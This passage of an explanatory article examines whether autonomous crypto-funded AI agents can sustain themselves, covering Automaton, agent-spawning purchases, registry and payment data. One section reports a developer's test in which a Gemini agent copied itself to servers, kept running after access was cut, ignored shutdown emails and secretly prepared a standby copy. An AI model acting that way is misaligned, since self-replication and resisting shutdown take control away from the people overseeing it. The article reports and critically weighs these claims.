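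Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* reports that the developer Nader Dabit replied that crypto has always advanced through strange experiments whose value became clear only later. This is a good reason to allow experiments, but not to run them unsupervised. Bankless recommends testing such agents in controlled settings. Neither article reports a reply from Wen. COAI Research's *Position* connects Automaton to "gradual disempowerment", the concern that people could slowly lose control of society as AI takes over more of its work.

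### What has happened to the agents since

There is little independent evidence that any Automaton agent has supported itself. Shortly after the launch, Bankless wrote that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale. About three months after the launch, Automaton had 4,524 GitHub stars, according to SourcePulse's *automaton*. OpenClaw had roughly 80 times as many in May.

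Fortune Cat's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article written in the name of an agent on Conway Cloud, reports more than 230 hours of operation (almost ten days) and about $7.61 in remaining credit. It is not possible to tell from the balance how much the agent earned and how much its creator put in.

Build or Die, a similar platform, publishes a list called *The Graveyard* of 66 agents that have stopped. Most stopped because the money their users had deposited ran out, and some because their users shut them down. One reached 653 cycles of activity and wrote in its last message that it regretted not doing more with an email list. Another seems to have been only a test, since it spent its 60 cycles writing the date to a file and reading it back. The list covers only agents that stopped, so it can't show what share survived.

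### An agent that bought a server for another agent

Agents can spend money without a person's help much more easily than they can earn it. On February 11, 2026, the developer Roland Bewick announced that his OpenClaw agent, Molty21, had set up a second agent called AuTomek. Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d’un agent IA OpenClaw* describes how Molty21 used a Bitcoin wallet from the company Alby to rent a server, then bought model credits from a seller called PayPerQ. Bewick wrote that people could now start "a whole team of bots without human intervention".

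The purchases are believable. Both sellers accept Bitcoin, and PayPerQ called this the first documented case of an agent buying its credits autonomously. But PayPerQ and Alby both benefit from the story, and Cryptoast's source was a post AuTomek wrote for Alby. AuTomek's job was marketing for Alby, so the agent's post about its own creation was effectively publicity.

Cryptoast calls the money Molty21's "pocket money", and nothing in its report suggests that the agent earned it. Bewick said that an agent needs only a Bitcoin wallet and a language model and can do the rest itself, but somebody still has to put money in the wallet. The case is decent evidence that a person can deliberately let an agent rent compute and launch another agent, but it doesn't test the break-even condition. If AuTomek's server needs a payment every month and Molty21 has no income, both agents still depend on whoever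 funds the wallet.

### An agent told that its owner had died

In November 2026 an open-source developer known as Vechen claimed that an agent had gone further and started earning. He ran Google's Gemini 4 Neon on an isolated virtual Mac, where it found a letter that said its owner had died but gave it no task. EconoTimes' *Gemini 4 Neon Made Server Copies in Two Tests, Developer Says* (2026) summarises his account. The agent found an empty account, an unusable payment card, a subscription with ten days left and a server due to shut down in 29 days. It then arranged to wake every 30 minutes, copied its setup to two servers, opened a crypto wallet and started more than 40 sub-agents, some of which worked on entries for online programming contests.

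The agent received its first prize about 30 hours after the letter. Soha's *Chủ nhân giả vờ qua đời, Gemini AI tự mở ví tiền*, a Vietnamese report, gives the total as two $3 prizes, paid in a stablecoin, which left the agent with about $5.52. That total of $6 is very little for the work of 40 sub-agents. Vechen announced that the AI no longer needed humans, although it relied on model access and a server provided by the owner who had pretended to die. When a payment problem interrupted its Google Cloud account, some of its backup services stopped.

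Reports disagree about what happened when Vechen tried to stop the agent. The Korean text of an OhmyNews article says it stopped working after he cut off its internet and cloud access. But the article also quotes him in English as saying he had cut its internet, its Google Cloud and the contest site, "and none of it worked". Soha likewise reports that the agent sent its traffic through another server and continued for 13 more hours before it was stopped, though it doesn't explain how. The Korean text is therefore probably a mistranslation.

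Vechen had deliberately given the agent its freedom, but once he began cutting its access, it held on to powers he was trying to withdraw. In a second test, he sent emails from an unfamiliar address telling the agent to shut down. He says it ignored the first email because it couldn't verify the sender, and after the next it prepared a standby copy on another machine. The copy never took over. Refusing an unverified order may be sensible, since otherwise any stranger could switch an agent off, but preparing a copy without telling the owner is more worrying.

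Almost all of this depends on Vechen's word. He told EconoTimes that nobody had independently reproduced the first test, that he hadn't yet published a written account of it, and that the second test was "an experiment, not research". He also said he never explicitly told the agent to resist shutdown or copy itself.

The setup still pushed the agent strongly in that direction. He had left login details for an unused server beside the letter, and OhmyNews reports that the agent was also told it needed nobody's permission. It ran on Octopus, Vechen's software, which lets agents schedule their work and change their code. Several other models, including Claude Fable 5.2, declined to continue on their own in the same situation. The result may therefore reflect this combination of model, software and letter more than AI agents in general.

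Vechen seems to have wanted to see what would happen, and perhaps to promote Octopus. He wasn't trying to make a living from the agent, and he apparently wanted to keep the ability to stop it.

### How many registered agents do anything

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents in a public register on a blockchain, and each Automaton agent is supposed to register under it. Each entry can link to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it, and other agents and people can rate the agent. This register might be a better way to count independent agents than announcements on X.

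For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration on three blockchains from the standard's launch in late January to May 13, 2026. They tried to fetch each registration's description file and checked whether it followed the standard and listed at least one service.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | No link to a description | No valid description | Valid description and a listed service |
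|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 71% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 17% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 73% | 15% |

The column for entries without a valid description includes those with no link. About 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid description and listed a service. Some of the others may work, because a description counted as invalid if one field didn't exactly match the standard. Listing a service doesn't prove that the service runs, or that the agent runs without a person.

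Many entries are probably placeholders that will never become agents. Owners who filled in an empty link nearly always did so within a day, so an entry that has been empty for weeks will probably stay empty. On Ethereum, people registered nearly half of the agents in batches, and the top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of them. Most entries on BNB Smart Chain have valid descriptions, but two templates account for 85.2% of the usable ones, and most advertise trading.

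It is even harder to tell from these entries how many people deliberately give agents autonomy. One wallet may hold hundreds of agents, and a platform may register agents for many users. The company Nookplot, for example, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. Plenty of independent agents never register, and some entries may be empty.

### What machine payments show

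Payments are better evidence of activity than registrations. Many of these agents use x402, a payment protocol developed by the crypto exchange Coinbase. An agent requests a web page or service, the server replies with a price, and the agent pays and receives it. No person has to open an account or approve the purchase, though the agent's owner can decide how much to put in its wallet.

Xiong and colleagues matched about 100 days of x402 payments on Base to the wallets of registered agents, leaving out payments that more than one agent could have received. The median agent received $0.70 in total and the average was $16.74, so a few agents must have received much more than the rest. These figures presumably cover only agents that received something. At four cents per wake-up, an agent that wakes every 30 minutes could run for about nine hours on $0.70 and for less than nine days on $16.74.

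Even these small receipts may overstate what agents earn from customers. An owner can pay her own agent from a second wallet to make it seem busy, and the payment looks like a customer's. Xiong and colleagues don't estimate how much x402 traffic is artificial in this way, but their ratings data suggest that people in this market do fake activity. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses there.

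They also traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. On Base, 90.6% of reviewers were in groups whose first money came from a common source, as were 73.5% on Ethereum and 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain. A shared source doesn't prove that one person controls a whole group, since strangers can get their first crypto from the same place. But many of the largest groups used the same labels and gave similar scores to long lists of agents, which looks automated. A fake rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, so it is worth posting even if it attracts little business.

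### How much of the independence is real

Agents with money can already rent servers, buy model calls, change their own scaffold and start other agents without a person approving each step, which is much of what these developers announced. Whether they can earn enough from customers to keep running is largely unproven. The $800 claim would be an exception if true, but it covers only four days. The original Spore.fun agent had over $100,000, but this depended on people speculating on its token.

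Survival alone is a poor test of independence, because an agent can make its money last by doing almost nothing. If each wake-up costs four cents and somebody else provides the server, an agent that wakes once a day can run for more than three years on $50. A useful test would count only payments from people unconnected with the owner, subtract all the costs in the break-even condition, and run for several months.

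Part of this test is fairly easy because anyone can see the payments into a blockchain wallet. Automaton also records the creator's address during setup, so outsiders could at least tell which payments came from that address. Conway Research could also publish how many of its agents have run for three months without a top-up from their creators, which would be much better evidence for Wen's claim than the number of agents people have launched.
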